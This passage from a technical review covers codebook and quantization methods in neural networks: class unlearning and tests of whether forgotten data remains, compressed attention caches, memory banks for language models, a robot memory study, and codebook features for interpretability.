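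On CIFAR-10 with the CLIP encoder, the original model correctly classified 96.5% of test images from the forget class and 92.6% from the other nine classes. Disabling 150,000 pairs reduced accuracy on the forget class to 10%, the level of random guessing. Disabling 180,000 pairs, about 17% of the total, reduced it to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes was 92.9%. Disabling every pair selected by 3,400 of the forget class's 5,000 training images had the same effect.

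All the methods in the table reduced accuracy on the forget class to 0%. The figures are relative changes in accuracy on the retained classes, with the CLIP encoder.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LACUNA-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, most-used pairs disabled | +0.36% | −0.20% | −0.17% | +0.15% |
| Bottleneck, pairs of sampled images disabled | +0.45% | −0.36% | −0.09% | −0.03% |
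| Linear layer, SCRUB | +1.62% | −0.91% | −1.10% | +7.31% |
| Linear layer, NegGrad+ | +0.49% | −0.63% | −1.34% | +2.45% |
| Linear layer, retrained | +1.82% | −0.39% | −2.03% | +5.16% |

Shah and colleagues count the smallest change in accuracy on the retained classes as the best result, which favors the bottleneck. But most users would welcome higher accuracy on those classes, and by that standard SCRUB did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its gains probably come partly from extra training, because the researchers had trained the linear layers for only one pass through those datasets, to match the bottleneck's accuracy.

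The bottleneck needed far less computation than the other methods. On ImageNet it took 3 to 6 trillion operations, compared with about 39,000 trillion for SCRUB and 5,600 trillion for retraining the linear layer. On CIFAR-10, retraining took only about 9 to 13 times as much computation as the bottleneck. The other methods used almost all of their computation to run images through the frozen encoder. Because the encoder's outputs never change, an operator who had stored them could avoid most of this computation, although SCRUB would still need about 87 trillion operations on ImageNet for its weight updates.

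The small changes in the table suggest that a forgotten class shares few important pairs with the retained ones. They don't show how many pairs it shares in total, because the decoder averages 256 values and can lose several without changing its prediction. Removing several classes at once revealed the sharing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the retained classes fell noticeably once the researchers removed more than six classes using sampled images, or more than eight using the most-used pairs.

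### CodeUnlearn: deleting words from a translator

Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024), in *CodeUnlearn*, applied the idea to a language model. They trained T5-small, which has an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes the output, to translate books from English to French. They put a codebook of 25,000 codes in the encoder's third layer, after the addition to the residual stream, so the whole vector for each token has to pass through the codebook. Tamkin and colleagues had placed theirs before that addition, which let information in the stream bypass the codes.

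A linear layer with a ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, first transforms the vector. The quantizer then adds up the eight codes closest in direction to the result, and another linear layer converts the sum back. Eight codes out of 25,000 can carry up to about 102 bits per token, so single codes need not correspond to single ideas. The researchers trained the codebook and the translator together because otherwise, they note, someone could undo the unlearning by removing the codebook.

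To find the codes for a topic such as "love", Wu and colleagues collected 500 passages containing the word. They made a control copy of each passage with an unrelated word in its place, and ran both sets through the model. For each code k they computed

R = log₂((fₖ + ε) / (gₖ + ε)),

where fₖ is how often the code is among the top matches in the original passages, gₖ is the same frequency in the control passages, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A code with frequencies of 4% and 1% has an R of about 2. They deleted every code with a positive R that passed a chi-squared test at p < 0.05. With thousands of codes to test and no stated correction for this, some may have passed by chance. To delete more codes, the researchers counted more of the top matches for each token, from 8 up to 104.

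The table shows the results at 104, as the percentage of the BLEU improvement from training that the model lost. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. A loss above 100% means the model translated worse than T5-small did before this training.

| Topic | Codes deleted | Loss on passages with the word | Loss on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 207 | 113% | 38% |
| Julien | 255 | 113% | 66% |
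| Captain | 137 | 72% | 10% |
| Poor | 151 | 71% | 27% |
| Wish | 217 | 145% | 88% |
| White | 179 | 157% | 10% |
| Black | 190 | 85% | 16% |

By this measure, the deletions always hurt the target passages more than other passages, but the damage to other passages was sometimes severe, especially for "wish". By another measure, BARTScore, deleting "black" hurt unrelated passages more (97%) than passages with the word (63%). The final translations were also closer in quality than the percentages suggest. After "Julien" was deleted, passages with the name had a BLEU score of 0.19 and other passages 0.16.

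Individual translations show what the model lost. With 16 codes deleted, it still translated "to love him" correctly. With 52 deleted, the French meant "to receive him". The name Julien became "je" (I) after 16 deletions and "M. Rochester" after 133. As in the image bottleneck, the quantizer switched to the most similar remaining codes. Deleting the codes for "love" also worsened translations of passages containing "like". Wu and colleagues regard this as a success because they want to remove the concept along with the word, but it would be unwanted damage if the goal were to remove only the word.

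### When the model no longer answers but the information remains

Both studies measured forgetting by the model's output. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two explanations for a low score. Unlearning may delete the features specific to a class from every layer, or it may only suppress them, leaving them in the middle layers but hidden at the output.

In the image bottleneck, the encoder is frozen, so it produces the same vectors before and after unlearning. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained a linear layer on vectors from the same CLIP encoder. After one pass through the training data, it recognized 96.9% of the test images from the CIFAR-10 forget class. Anyone with the encoder and some labeled images could add such a layer. Shah and colleagues concede that the encoder may retain information about the forget set, and that their method could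 therefore count as "weak unlearning".

However, the encoder learned to separate these images during its earlier training, so retraining the bottleneck without the class would not remove this ability either. Even a network trained from scratch without a class can learn features that distinguish its images. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 without one class and then fitted a new linear classifier to their features. The classifier recognized 77% of images from the missing class. Recognizing a class from a model's features is therefore weak evidence that the forget set left a trace, and a fair test compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data.

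Gao and colleagues also show that 0% accuracy on a class is weak evidence that a network has forgotten it. They applied a form of gradient ascent to only the last layer of a trained network. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% and accuracy on the others stayed at 93%, but the features didn't change.

The bottleneck's direct traces of the forget set are in its values and keys. Disabling a pair leaves its value in the model file, so anyone who can edit the file can enable the pair again. An operator could prevent this by overwriting the values, which would take almost no effort. If the operator disabled only the most-used pairs, rarely used ones would still hold some information learned from the forget class. The keys carry a fainter trace, because the researchers had positioned them using all the training images, including those of the forget class.

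In CodeUnlearn, the layers before the codebook still process "love" as before, and over 99% of the codes remain. Because attention in those layers mixes information between words, the codes for neighboring words may also carry some of the meaning of "love". Training the model together with its codebook should make it harder to bypass the codebook, but Wu and colleagues report no attempt to do so.

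### Which attacks the researchers ran

Shah and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell a forgotten class from one the model had never seen. They trained a bottleneck on nine CIFAR-10 classes, disabled key-value pairs until its loss on one of those classes matched its loss on the unseen tenth, and gave the attacker the losses on individual images. The attacker was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% against a version of SCRUB and 50% for guessing. The method therefore protects well against an attacker who sees only losses, but someone with the model file could see which keys are disabled.

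They also trained the unlearned models for ten more passes through the retain set, and the forgotten class stayed at 0%. This training included no images of that class, so the result is only weak evidence of how easily the models could relearn it. Neither study reports a relearning test with forgotten data or an attempt to extract the deleted information.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran a relearning test on other unlearning methods. They fine-tuned each model on five images from the forgotten class and counted the passes it took to reach 90% accuracy on that class. Seven of ten models retrained without the class reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. Models unlearned with a method called SSD took only 25 to 35, so they evidently kept something that retraining would have removed. Models unlearned with another method, Amnesiac, did not recover within the test. *Source-Free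 Class Relearning* (2026) reports that relearning attacks on models unlearned with a method called DELETE raised accuracy on forgotten classes from 0–28% to 80–100%.

Jang and colleagues tried to restore forgotten classes without training. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features of a class, copied the original model's values for them into the unlearned model, and amplified the difference tenfold. Accuracy on the forgotten class recovered strongly with most of the 12 methods they tested. It also recovered in models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, reaching up to 99.6% on CIFAR-10. Because the test brings in information from the original model, a high score mainly shows that the later layers still respond to these features. It doesn't prove that the unlearned model could produce them itself. Resetting the weights of the last layers prevented any recovery.

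### Memories with one entry per item

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest later design, MUNKEY, which replaces shared codes with a separate entry for every training image. Each entry pairs a learned vector with a fixed key from a frozen encoder. To classify a new image, MUNKEY retrieves the entries with the most similar keys and passes their vectors to a transformer along with the image. MUNKEY can forget a single image by deleting its entry, but its memory grows with the dataset.

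The researchers compared each method with its own retrained version on four measures: three accuracies and an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. When they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, MUNKEY differed from its retrained version by an average of 0.56 percentage points, compared with 2.71 for the best competing method. On a set of skin-disease images with 2% removed, the two best methods were almost tied, at 1.57 and 1.61.

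MUNKEY's transformer was also trained on the forgotten images, so its weights could contain traces of them. During training, Laguna and colleagues randomly hid either the image or the memory entry to encourage the system to keep details of individual images in the memory. When they removed the memory and attacked the transformer alone, the attack did little better than guessing. They present this as empirical evidence and offer no formal guarantee.

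*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) tests the memory itself after a deletion. Its model reads a text and adds each fact to a single memory vector, so it can erase a fact by subtracting what it added. Recall of the erased fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, while recall of the other facts was 84.1%. Recall of the erased fact from the memory alone was 3.5%, so the fact was not still stored there and suppressed by the rest of the model. The facts came from a text the model had just read, and subtracting them doesn't affect what it learned in training.

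## Quantized attention caches and memory banks, 2023 to 2026

A language model's attention cache grows with every token, like any memory that stores one entry per item. Szecsenyi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-FSQ*, calculate the cache's size for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Each token takes 4,096 bytes per layer, or 144 KiB across all layers. The model's weights occupy 15.3 GiB, so a graphics card with 16 GiB of memory has room for only about 5,000 tokens. Computing time also grows, because the model compares each new token's query with every cached key. A text twice as long therefore needs about four times as many comparisons.

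A codebook can reduce the computation or the memory that attention needs. If many tokens share a key, the model can handle them together and make fewer comparisons. Each token takes less space if the cache holds indices or coarsely rounded numbers.

### Grouping past tokens by code

In ordinary attention, a query q reads from past tokens with keys kⱼ and values vⱼ by computing

o = Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ).

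Lingle (2023), in *Transformer-VQ*, replaced each key with the nearest of K codes c₁, …, c_K. All tokens whose keys map to code s now have the same factor exp(q·cₛ), so the sum can run over codes instead of tokens:

o = Σₛ exp(q·cₛ) Uₛ / Σₛ exp(q·cₛ) Nₛ.

Here Uₛ is the sum of the values of all past tokens with code s, and Nₛ is the number of those tokens.

Suppose there are two codes, A and B, and exp(q·c) is 1 for A and 3 for B. Three past tokens have code A and the values 2, 4 and 6. Two have code B and the values 1 and 5. Computing attention token by token gives (2 + 4 + 6 + 3·1 + 3·5) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 30/9. Grouping the tokens by code gives (1·12 + 3·6) / (1·3 + 3·2), which is also 30/9.

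The grouping only factors out a number that the tokens in a group share, so the result equals ordinary attention over the quantized keys. All of the error comes from replacing each key with its code. Lingle shows that if queries point equally in all directions and don't depend on the keys, the average squared error in the scores is proportional to the squared quantization error of the keys. Picking the nearest code then minimizes this average error, but queries in a trained model may not meet these conditions.

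When a new token arrives, the program adds the token's value to one of the K sums and 1 to one of the K counts. The table never gets longer, so a query takes the same amount of computation however many tokens the table covers.

If a token's score also depends on how far back it is, two tokens with the same code no longer have the same factor. Lingle therefore uses position only for nearby tokens. The program divides the text into blocks of 512 tokens, scores each token in the current and previous blocks separately, and puts everything older into the table. With 512 codes, a query needs at most 512 + 1,024 = 1,536 comparisons. Near the end of a 131,072-token text, ordinary attention would need about 131,000. Total time therefore grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square.

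Only the keys are discrete. The values remain continuous vectors, which the table sums. The codebook therefore limits how precisely a query can select past tokens, but it puts no fixed limit on what each value contains.

In 2023 the design was competitive with other models for long texts. On Enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text, it needed 0.99 bits to predict each byte, the same as a large Transformer-XL, an earlier model with about 50% more parameters. The best model in Lingle's comparison needed 0.94. On a collection of old books, its word-level perplexity was 26.6, compared with a previous best of 26.5. Training ran over three times as fast as with full attention on sequences of 8,192 tokens and over 12 times as fast on sequences of 32,768.

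The models in these comparisons differ in many other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of quantizing the keys. The closest measure is a test of codebook size. Increasing the codebook from 256 to 512 to 1,024 codes lowered the bits per byte from 1.010 to 1.005 to 1.000, and each doubling made a training step about 8% to 11% slower. The scores are also a weak test of long-term memory, because recent text is enough to predict most bytes. When Lingle removed the table of older tokens, the bits per byte rose only from 1.010 to 1.026.

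### Compressing the cache of an existing model

Transformer-VQ learns its codes while the whole model trains. Szecsenyi and colleagues instead convert a model that someone has already trained. Their method uses finite scalar quantization (FSQ), so it needs no learned codebook. Keys and values both come from the same vector, the layer's normalized input from the residual stream, and the method compresses that vector once instead of compressing every key and value:

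1. A linear encoder turns the vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B, into a shorter one, for example with 256 numbers.
2. The quantizer rounds each number to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits.
3. The cache stores the 256 rounded numbers in 128 bytes instead of 4,096, a compression of 32×.
4. When a later token reads from the cache, a linear decoder rebuilds the keys and values for all attention heads.

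The decoder can rebuild the values after attention has averaged the stored codes zₜ, because Σₜ aₜ(Wzₜ) = W(Σₜ aₜzₜ), where the aₜ are the attention weights and W is the part of the decoder that produces values. But it has to rebuild every key at every step, because the model rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position. Transformer-FSQ therefore reduces storage but not the number of query-key comparisons.

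To convert a model, the researchers fit the encoder and decoder to a sample of its activations. They then train only these new parts, with the quantizer in place, on one token of text for every four parameters in the model.

They compared the result with two methods that need no training. KIVI uses ordinary low-bit storage, keeping each number in the keys and values at 2 bits, except for the most recent tokens, which stay at full precision. VecInfer uses learned codebooks for the keys and values. They tested the methods on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding a planted item in a long text, using 8,192 tokens. The table shows each method's average score as a share of the uncompressed model's.

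| Method | Compression | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VecInfer | 4.3× | 93% | 96% |
| KIVI | 4.9× | 45% | 89% |
| Transformer-FSQ | 8× | 78% | 72% |
| Transformer-FSQ | 32× | 31% | 54% |
| VecInfer | 35.9× | 3% | 11% |
| Transformer-FSQ | 97.5× | 6% | 25% |

VecInfer's learned codebooks did better than Transformer-FSQ below about 5× compression. At 4×, Transformer-FSQ kept only 79% of the score on the smallest model. From 12× upward, Transformer-FSQ did better. It still kept over half of the score at 12×, while VecInfer had fallen to 6% on the smallest model at 12.7×.

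Part of this advantage comes from training, which KIVI and VecInfer did not use. A fairer test on the smallest model compared several trained versions at the same 80 bytes per token per layer, a compression of 51×. The uncompressed model scored 0.718.

| What the 80 bytes held | Score |
|---|---|
| 160 numbers with 16 fixed levels (Transformer-FSQ) | 0.177 |
| 128 numbers in an ordinary 4-bit format, plus scaling factors | 0.151 |
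| 160 numbers with 16 fixed levels, rounded only after training | 0.136 |
| 40 numbers at 16-bit precision | 0.001 |

Most of the benefit came from storing many coarse numbers instead of a few precise ones. The advantage of fixed levels over the ordinary 4-bit format was small, and the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlapped. Rounding during training also helped, as it did for the recurrent networks of 1993. None of the trained alternatives used a learned codebook, so the test doesn't show whether one would have matched the fixed levels.

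At 32× compression, the converted Qwen3-8B generated text about as fast as the original, and the card that had room for 5,000 tokens with the original model could hold roughly 170,000. Szecsenyi and colleagues calculate a capacity of 1.39 million tokens at 256×. They did not report this model's RULER score at that ratio, but it was a quarter of the original's at 97.5× and zero at 410×.

These codes are discrete, but there are too many to use as a vocabulary. Each token is stored at each layer as 256 numbers with 16 possible levels each, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ codes, so practically every token gets its own code. Compression at this scale therefore doesn't produce the countable symbols that make a small codebook attractive for logging or editing.

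### Codes as the memory, and codes as an index

An attention cache lasts only while the text is being processed. A system needs a persistent store to answer questions about documents or conversations from earlier sessions. Two projects from 2026 use codebooks for such stores in opposite ways.

*Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Katraouras and Rafailidis, 2026) stores each document as codebook indices and discards the document itself. It builds on MAC, an earlier system in which an encoder turns each document into 12 or 24 vectors and stores them in a memory bank. When a question arrives, a second network reads the whole bank and produces a few vectors, which the program inserts into the attention layers of the language model that answers. Memory Bank Compression adds a codebook of 512 codes and stores indices instead of vectors. Adding a document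 requires no training, only one pass through the encoder and a search for the nearest codes.

The paper's formula assigns one index to each document, which would allow at most 512 different memories for the 1,665 documents in each test. The reported memory sizes suggest that each document gets more than one index. The bank for the largest model grows by about 220 bytes per news article, close to the size of 24 eight-byte indices.

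With LLaMA-2-7B as the language model and 1,600 news articles in the bank, MAC used 700.5 MB and Memory Bank Compression used 8.34 MB, about 8 MB of which was the codebook. On Wikipedia articles, Memory Bank Compression's bank was 0.3% the size of MAC's. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one on three question sets.

| Method, with LLaMA-2-7B | StreamingQA (news) | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | ArchivalQA (older news) |
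|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all tokens of the new documents | 11.8% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| MAC | 14.0% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Memory Bank Compression | 16.0% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

The smaller memory gave better answers, but the codebook may not be the reason. Katraouras and Rafailidis also added small trainable matrices to the language model's attention layers. MAC has no such matrices, and they did not test either change alone. Both systems answered most questions incorrectly. The comparison includes neither a model with an empty memory bank nor a system that searches the original text, so it is unclear how many correct answers came from the bank rather than from what the language model already knew.

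The system answered questions about older documents almost as well after new ones were added. When the bank grew from 200 to 1,600 news articles, the system kept 96% of its original score on questions about the first 200, compared with 95% for MAC. Resetting rarely used codes during training kept the codebook's perplexity above 100 with LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 24 without resets. Both figures are far below 512, the number of codes available.

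*MemCode* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text and uses codes only to find it. A language model first rewrites each conversation as short facts that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns and dates in place of words like "yesterday". The system stores each fact with a pointer to the original dialogue and indexes it by an embedding and a list of codes. The embedding is a vector of 768 numbers, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. To produce the codes, an encoder turns each token of the fact into a vector, and a quantizer assigns each vector to one of 1,024 codes, which the researchers trained on everyday dialogues and then froze.

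The code index relies on which codes tend to occur in the same facts. Let M_ab be the number of facts that contain both code a and code b. If a question contains code a, the system gives code b the score

log((N + 1) / (nₐ + 1)) · α · M_ab / Σ_b′ M_ab′,

where N is the number of facts, nₐ is the number that contain a, and α is 0.3. A fact's score is the highest score that any of its codes receives from any code in the question. The logarithm favors rare codes. Suppose there are 1,000 facts and half of a's co-occurrences are with b. If a appears in 9 facts, b scores 0.69, and if a appears in 499 facts, b scores only 0.10. The system retrieves 20 facts by embedding, adds 20 others by code, and gives their text to the language model along with some of the original dialogue.

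Li and colleagues tested MemCode on LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the facts, answered the questions and graded the answers. MemCode answered 78.1% correctly, compared with 73.8% when the model received the full conversation and 72.0% for LightMem, the best competing memory system. A later step that merges related facts raised MemCode's score to 79.6%. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, MemCode scored 77.2% without merging, and LightMem scored 68.6%.

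Most of MemCode's performance depends on the rewriting. Without it, accuracy on LoCoMo fell to 53.8%. Another experiment measured what the codes add by keeping the stored facts fixed and changing only how the system picked 40 of them.

| How the system picked the facts | Accuracy on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| 40 by embedding | 74.6% |
| 20 by embedding, 20 by keyword search | 76.8% |
| From a graph of linked facts (HippoRAG2) | 77.9% |
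| 20 by embedding, 20 by code | 78.1% |

Each second search method tested improved the results, and ordinary keyword search provided more than half of the gain. Codes and keywords led to different verdicts on 189 questions; the codes were right on 105 and the keywords on 84. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. On questions about time, the codes led 35 to 15, a split that chance would rarely produce. The graph did almost as well as the codes, but building it took 12,779 extra calls to a language model, and each search took nearly 50 times as long. The evidence for using codes as an index is therefore stronger on efficiency than on accuracy.

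MemCode also uses its codebook unevenly. Ten codes account for 39% of all assignments, and an average conversation uses 217 of the 1,024 codes. Within a conversation, the entropy of code use averages 6 bits, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 64.

If two documents in Memory Bank Compression have the same indices, nothing in the bank distinguishes them. If two facts in MemCode have the same codes, the search may return an irrelevant one, but both texts remain intact and the language model can ignore the wrong one. People can also read, correct or delete MemCode's facts, because they are stored as text and not because of the codebook. Katraouras and Rafailidis do not report whether the codes in Memory Bank Compression correspond to anything a person would recognize.

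### A robot that remembers in seven bits

In the systems described so far, a codebook mainly saves space or time. *Remember what you did?* (2026), a robot study, instead uses one because a more detailed memory made the robot perform worse.

The robot learns from human demonstrations, and its tasks require it to remember what it has done. In one simulated task, it has to push a T-shaped block into three goal areas in any order without repeating one. A camera image taken midway doesn't show which areas the block has already visited.

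A recurrent network with 64 units reads the camera image, the arm's position and the last action at each step. Before the robot learns to act, this network learns to reconstruct the whole sequence of past actions as 32 coefficients for each dimension of movement, which describe only the slow, large-scale shape of the path. A quantizer then replaces the network's state with the nearest of 128 codes, and the part of the system that chooses the next actions gets information about the past only through this code.

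The code carries at most 7 bits, which is more than enough for this task because there are only eight combinations of visited and unvisited areas. The recurrent state stays continuous from step to step, unlike in the quantized recurrent networks of the 1990s, so the quantizer limits what the action policy can read but not what the network can store.

The table shows the success rate on the three-goal task when the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. It also includes a policy without memory, for comparison.

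| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 94% |
| Continuous state in place of the code | 60% |
| Raw positions as the reconstruction target | 66% |
| Memory and policy trained together from the start | 66% |
| Pretrained memory, never adjusted to the policy | 80% |
| Pretrained memory, adjusted immediately | 46% |
| No memory | 56% |

With a continuous state, the robot did barely better than with no memory. The paper's explanation is that the policy used the state's fine detail to recognize individual demonstrations, when it needed only the stage of the task. New attempts never match a demonstration exactly, so what the policy learned this way did not help with them. This is some of the clearest evidence that a discrete bottleneck helps generalization, because the difference is large and only the quantizer changed. But it comes from a single simulated task, and the study did not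 test other ways of limiting the detail, such as adding noise or using a smaller continuous state.

The full method first trains the policy with the memory frozen, then trains both together. Joint training made the memory less accurate but more useful for acting. The error on its original task, reconstructing past actions, rose from 0.35 to 1.46, while the success rate rose to 94%, compared with 80% for the version with a frozen memory.

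On a real robot arm, the full method succeeded in 7 of 10 trials on each of three tasks and in 11 of 15 on a fourth, finding the one hole that accepts a peg. Four other methods never succeeded on the first three tasks, and the best of them succeeded in 5 of 15 trials on the fourth by guessing the right hole at the first attempt. In simulation, the full method did slightly worse than a policy without memory (50% against 54%) on a door-opening task that required little memory. The study did not repeat the no-quantizer test on the real robot.

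### What the codes lose

Losing detail was acceptable for the robot because its tasks depended on a few facts about the past. With a language model, it is impossible to predict which detail will be needed to answer a later question.

In Transformer-VQ, the loss follows from the formula. In the worked example, the tokens with the values 2, 4 and 6 share a code, so a query can raise or lower their weights only together and can't pick out the 6. Suppose a text lists the combinations of two lockers, and one layer maps the attention keys for both entries to the same code. Once the entries have moved into the table, that layer returns a blend of the two. Another layer, which has its own codebook, may still separate them. Such errors would barely change the scores on Lingle's benchmarks, because those scores average over every byte or word in a text.

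RULER measures them more directly. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results with Transformer-FSQ on five of the tasks.

| Task | Uncompressed | 8× | 32× | 97.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a single planted item, easiest version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Find one item among distractors, version 1 | 100% | 82% | 62% | 20% |
| Find one item among distractors, version 2 | 96% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Find one item among distractors, version 3 | 100% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
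| Track variables through a text | 90% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

An answer counts as correct only if it contains the planted value, so the results show that exact values can survive heavy compression. The model loses the ability to tell similar entries apart at much lower compression. At 8×, it still found a lone item every time but almost always failed the hardest version with distractors, a failure that a benchmark with only one planted item would not have detected.

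Some of the damage comes from the conversion, not only from using too few bits. On the smallest model, success on version 2 fell from 82% to 41% at a compression of only 2×, and it was no better at 4×. Szecsenyi and colleagues point out that at such low ratios, the encoder starts with duplicate copies of the same directions, so part of the cache holds the same information twice.

Deleting tokens causes different failures from quantizing them. PyramidKV, which keeps some tokens at full precision and discards the rest, never found the planted item in one of the single-item tasks at 12× compression, while Transformer-FSQ always did. But PyramidKV scored 87% on variable tracking, against 58% for Transformer-FSQ. On questions about long stories, PyramidKV scored 18.8 at about 27×, slightly above the uncompressed model's 17.4, while Transformer-FSQ scored 8.5 at 32×. Coarse codes make every token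 a little less precise, which is worse than losing some tokens entirely if the answer depends on a few passages that the deletion rule happens to keep.

In Memory Bank Compression, 24 indices into a codebook of 512 hold at most 216 bits, about as much as 27 characters of plain text. At a codebook perplexity of about 100, the limit is closer to 160 bits, or 20 characters. A news article contains many names, dates and figures, and most of them can't be recovered from the bank unless the language model can guess them from context. The low scores don't measure this loss, because MAC, which stores the vectors themselves, scored even lower.

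Li and colleagues kept the text in MemCode partly for this reason. Their index still has to preserve some detail, because the language model can't use a fact that the search doesn't find. When they made the codes coarser, with fewer than one per token, accuracy fell on questions about time and on questions that combine several facts, but barely changed on questions about a single fact.

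## Codebooks inside a language model, 2023

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman put codebooks into the layers that do a language model's computing, whereas codebooks in attention caches and memory banks compress what the model looks up. They wanted to let people read what the model is representing from the codes in use, and change its behavior by switching codes on. Changing a model's behavior by editing its internal activations while it runs is called steering.

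### More features than neurons

A neuron is a single number in a layer's activation vector. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model harder to read than if each neuron stood for one feature of the text, such as "this is a month". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible reason, which they call superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap slightly.

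Three features can fit into two dimensions if each has a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two. If only feature A is active, the vector's dot product with A's direction is 1, and with each of the other two it is −0.5. A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the next layer correctly receives only A's signal. If A and B are active together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each appear half as strong as they are. This interference matters little if features are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and recover artificial features, and found that the networks used superposition when the features were sparse. When the features were always active, the networks kept only the most important ones. They caution that it is unclear how much of this applies to real models.

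Under superposition, looking at neurons one by one is misleading, because each neuron's activation depends on several features. A codebook can have many more codes than the layer has neurons, so in principle every feature could have its own code.

### From an activation to a sum of codes

The quantizer in codebook features differs from the nearest-code rule in two ways. It compares an activation a with each code c by cosine similarity, a·c / (‖a‖‖c‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It then replaces the activation with the sum of the k most similar codes.

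If the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), k is 2, and the activation is (0.9, 0.2), the cosine similarities are 0.98, 0.22 and 0.84, so the layer passes on (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). It would pass on the same vector for (1.8, 0.4), because cosine similarity ignores length. Both selected codes are added at full weight, although (1, 0) matched better than (1, 1).

The sum (2, 1) is a poor copy of (0.9, 0.2), and (1, 0) alone would have been closer. The rule ranks each code separately, without accounting for their sum, so training has to adjust the codes and the model until the model can use the sums. Tamkin and colleagues insert the codebooks into a pretrained model and fine-tune everything together to predict the next token. A second loss pulls the sum of the selected codes toward the activation. Without it, codes can keep growing, because their length doesn't affect whether they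 are selected. Their largest model predicted about 46% of tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 38.5% when they started from random weights, and to 31.2% when they trained only the codebooks and froze the rest of the model.

Each attention head can have its own codebook, and so can each MLP. The model applies a head's codebook before projecting the head's output into the residual stream. A codebook has 10,000 codes unless stated otherwise.

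An unordered choice of k codes from C carries at most log₂ (C choose k) bits. Tamkin and colleagues compare this limit with the size of ordinary activations.

| What a layer passes on | Maximum bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each | 16,384 |
| 1,024 numbers with 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 |

In a summary for the research group FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues describe this as shrinking the information more than 100-fold while accuracy usually falls by less than 5%. The factor compares storage formats. The original model probably used much less than the full 16,384 bits, since a network rarely depends on the last digits of its activations. The factor also depends on how many attention heads one counts. Counting one head, with 8 codes carrying 91 bits, gives a 180-fold reduction. The largest model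 has 16 heads per layer, which together can pass on 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, so counting them all gives a reduction of about 11-fold.

As with other codebooks, much of this capacity goes unused. In a small model described below, only 11 of the 10,000 codes in the first MLP's codebook were ever active, so that codebook could carry about 3.5 bits instead of 14. Most of the codes in the model's other codebooks were also unused. But starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate, so the spare codes seem to help during training.

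### A text with 100 known states

The researchers needed data with known features to check the codes against. They built a finite-state machine with 100 states and gave each state ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. The training text consists of walks through this machine, with each state written as two digits, so the states 18, 00 and 39 become 1 8 0 0 3 9. A four-layer transformer reads the digits one at a time and predicts the next. To do this, it must detect which digits belong together, identify the state and have learned which states can follow it.

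The table shows how often the models' own output followed the machine's rules. A next state picked at random would be valid 10% of the time.

| Location of the codebooks | Active codes per codebook (k) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | – | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.39% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 91.53% |
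| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 95.82% |

Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the model in the third row, which is the easiest to read because every codebook passes on a single code. In its last three MLP layers, they found codes that respond to one particular state, such as a code that switches on at the 0 of state 40. Other codes respond to a state together with the first digit of the next one, and there are 686 such combinations. Each MLP layer in this model has 128 neurons, enough for the 100 states but not for the combinations as well.

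The codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%, meaning that on average 97.1% of a code's activations occurred in the right state. The researchers compared each code with the best neuron for the same state, setting the neuron's threshold so that it caught the same share of the state's occurrences as the code did. These neurons averaged 70.5% precision, which is good evidence that the codebook separated features that the neurons mix.

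The separation was cleanest in the early layers. In later layers, several states often shared a code, and states that shared a code tended to have similar predictions for the next digit. The researchers suspect that the model shifts from identifying the state to preparing its prediction. Similarly, software that merges equivalent states in a machine extracted from a recurrent network groups them by what can follow them.

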